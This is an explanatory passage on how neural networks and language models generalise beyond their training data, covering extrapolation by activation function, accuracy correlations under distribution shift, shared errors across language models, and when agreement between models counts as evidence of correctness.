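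Their main example is a small network trained to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. A ReLU network's output is made of straight pieces, and beyond its last bend it continues in a straight line. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so for x above 3 the network predicts roughly 6x − 9.

| x | True value x² | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 12.25 | 12 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 |
| 30 | 900 | 171 |

Several such networks would agree fairly well with one another because they have all learned a similar slope at the edge of the data, but they would all be badly wrong at x = 30. A sigmoid activation levels off in both directions, and the sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained instead flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. With GELU, an activation common in language models, 14 of 15 trained networks diverged on both sides. One of their GELU networks gave about 1,100 at x =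 200, where the true value is 40,000. The behavior that networks share far from the data therefore depends on their activation function, just as similarity depended on architecture for the unfamiliar molecules.

The same behavior gives the right answer if the true function is made of straight pieces. A ReLU network trained on |x| over a range that includes zero predicts |x| with almost no error far outside that range. For this to work, the network must be able to represent the true function, and the data must cover enough of it. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth could represent the rest, but its data don't determine where the other teeth are.

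Rocha and colleagues go further and argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something with the same structure as the process that generated the data. This condition is reasonable for being exactly right at any distance, but too strict for ordinary purposes, because at x = 3.5 the straight line is only 2 per cent out. Their claim about confidence is better supported. In one of their tests, the correct rule and the training data were enough to work out 56.3 per cent of the distant answers, but ensembles of networks were confident and wrong on those same questions.

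### Accuracy on two distributions

Most changes that a model encounters in practice are milder than these. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared a wide range of image models on familiar and shifted test sets, including new versions of ImageNet, satellite images and photographs of wildlife. Models with higher accuracy on the familiar images also had higher accuracy on the shifted ones, and the relation was close enough to predict one from the other. It held across architectures, training set sizes and lengths of training.

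This is the nearest thing in the field to a prediction across conditions. A developer tests some older models on both sets, fits a line, and uses it to estimate how a new model should do on the shifted set from its accuracy on the original one. But fitting the line requires measurements under the new conditions. The line also gives only how many images a model gets right, so two models at the same point on it may fail on different images.

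The relation also allows considerable variation among models of similar accuracy. For example, the copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their seed were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but not on pixelated ones. A line fitted to models of very different quality can match the overall trend and still be no use for choosing between those copies. Miller and colleagues themselves found weaker correlations for some artificially damaged images and for tissue slides from different hospitals.

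In other cases the relation is reversed. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets on which the models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. This can happen when models differ in how much they rely on a misleading cue, such as the scanner's mark. In an invented example, a model that uses only the fluid in the lungs is right on 88 per cent of images at both hospitals. One that relies partly on the scanner's mark is right on 91 per cent at the first hospital and 80 per cent at the second, and one that relies on it heavily is right on 94 and 70 per cent. If the models had differed mainly in how much training they received, the ones that did better at the first hospital would probably have done better at the second too.

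The sign of the relation therefore depends on how the compared models differ. Teney and colleagues add that researchers often keep only the models with the best accuracy on familiar data, which, when the relation is inverse, means discarding the ones that would do best elsewhere. Inverse relations may therefore be more common than published comparisons suggest.

Errors in the training data can have the same effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the right answer, can be enough to make the correlation negative. A model that fits every training example, including some with wrong labels, has to give weight to accidental details that pick out the mislabelled ones. These extra weights do little harm at the first hospital if the details vary little there, but they can do much more harm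 where the details vary more.

### Data, architecture and loss

For language models, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, asked what determines the relation between the losses on two kinds of text. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different stages of training. If Lₓ is the loss on one dataset and L_y the loss on another, a curve of the form

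L_y ≈ K(Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + E_y

fitted well in most cases. Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses that this kind of model could reach on each dataset, and K and κ are fitted constants.

The researchers then changed one feature of the training at a time. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect on the curve, and the way the text was split into tokens had a small effect. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier words, also made little difference. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. The table shows models with about 420 million weights after 8 billion tokens. "General text" is the average loss over five collections of web text and similar material, and "test questions" is the average loss on the correct answers to standard tests.

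| Training text | Mamba, general text | Mamba, test questions | Llama, general text | Llama, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.63 | 3.88 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 (web pages) | 3.61 | 4.75 | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 3.41 | 4.70 | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The Llama models in the first two rows have the same loss on general text, but their losses on the test questions differ by 0.74. Llama and Mamba models trained on the same text have losses on the test questions that differ by at most 0.16.

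So a researcher who knows the curve for one architecture can predict fairly well how another will do on the same tests, if both train on the same data. This is a real prediction across systems, but it depends on the shared data. For a new training set, she would have to fit a new curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not have matched pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and the models they trained themselves were small. They also leave open whether models on the same curve behave alike on individual questions.

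This result seems to conflict with the findings on scientific models, where architecture mattered more on unfamiliar inputs. Distance from the training data may explain the difference. Web text contains much of the vocabulary and many of the facts in the test questions, whereas a collection of crystals contains nothing like a large organic molecule. The studies also made different comparisons, one of average losses and the other of representations.

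### Language models that make the same mistakes

Two models with the same accuracy might fail on different questions, and then one could check the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
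|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance in every pair on the HuggingFace leaderboard and in 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after allowing for shared company and architecture. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

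Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. If c is the observed agreement and c₀ the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, the measure is

κ = (c − c₀)/(1 − c₀)

Two independent models that each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65 per cent of them (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If they agree on 80 per cent, κ, which measures agreement beyond that expected level, is 0.42. Among 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose strongly with accuracy.

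Both chance levels assume that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to choose any wrong option. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, and students who have never met make the same mistakes on exams. Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 per cent of questions and good models answer these correctly. For a model marked wrong on 40 per cent of questions, these questions make up about one in thirteen of its apparent errors. For a model marked wrong on 10 per cent, they make up nearly one in three, and it will agree with other good models on all of them. Goel and colleagues checked a related explanation, that the questions better models still get wrong are harder, and found that similarity rose only slightly with difficulty.

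Sometimes nearly every model gives the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a test of more than 12,000, each with up to ten options. It also reports that all 37 gave the same wrong answer to one question, and that 36 did so on six others. If the models chose at random among nine wrong options, about 23 per cent of them would pick the most popular one.

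*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Shared errors alone do not explain this gap, because a vote that includes weak models can lose to the best one even if their errors are independent. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. If the questions had four options, that figure would not show that the group knew much, since 15 random guesses would include a right answer 98.7 per cent of the time.

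Shared errors cause practical problems. Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another, and a judge that makes the same mistake will mark a wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each of twenty firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings were random and independent.

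### When agreement is evidence

Suppose that two models answer a question in the same way and nobody knows the right answer. Let R be the probability that both are right on questions of this kind, W the probability that both are wrong, and q the chance that they choose the same answer when both are wrong. The probability that their shared answer is right is then

R / (R + qW)

The next table uses invented values of R and W. Each model is right 90 per cent of the time in the first row and 50 per cent of the time in the others.

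| Kind of question | R | W | q | How often they agree | Shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 90% | 96% |
| Unfamiliar, independent errors | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 33% | 75% |
| Unfamiliar, shared errors | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 75% | 53% |

In the last row the models agree more than twice as often as in the row above, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, raising the chance of a right answer only from 50 to 53 per cent. Agreement is evidence of truth to the extent that the models would have disagreed if they had been wrong. For the same reason, more models with the same errors add little evidence, as the formula for the effective number of models implies.

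Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because when two models give different answers, at least one is wrong. Their average error rate must therefore be at least half the rate at which they disagree. The two copies of ResNet-50 that disagreed on about half of the ObjectNet pictures must have been wrong on at least a quarter of them on average, and the true figure was about three quarters. Disagreement can thus show that models are unreliable even without labels, but high agreement sets no upper limit on how often they are wrong.

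Before a hospital has any diagnoses of its own, it can still investigate why the models agree. It can check that their answers vary from patient to patient, since a model that has drifted to a constant gives everyone much the same probability. It can also test for a shared shortcut by altering the suspected cause. If staff digitally remove the scanner's mark from the new images and both models' answers stay the same, the mark does not explain the agreement. The hospital can also choose models that are likely to make different mistakes, such as one trained on radiologists' diagnoses and another on laboratory results. If those two agree, a common error in the labels is a less likely explanation.

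None of these checks covers a cause nobody has thought of, so a sample of labelled cases from the new conditions is more useful than any number of extra models. Suppose doctors establish the correct diagnosis for 100 randomly chosen patients on whom the models agree, and the models are right about 90 of them. The hospital can then be 95 per cent confident that when the models agree, they are right roughly 82 to 95 per cent of the time, as long as its patients and scanners stay the same.
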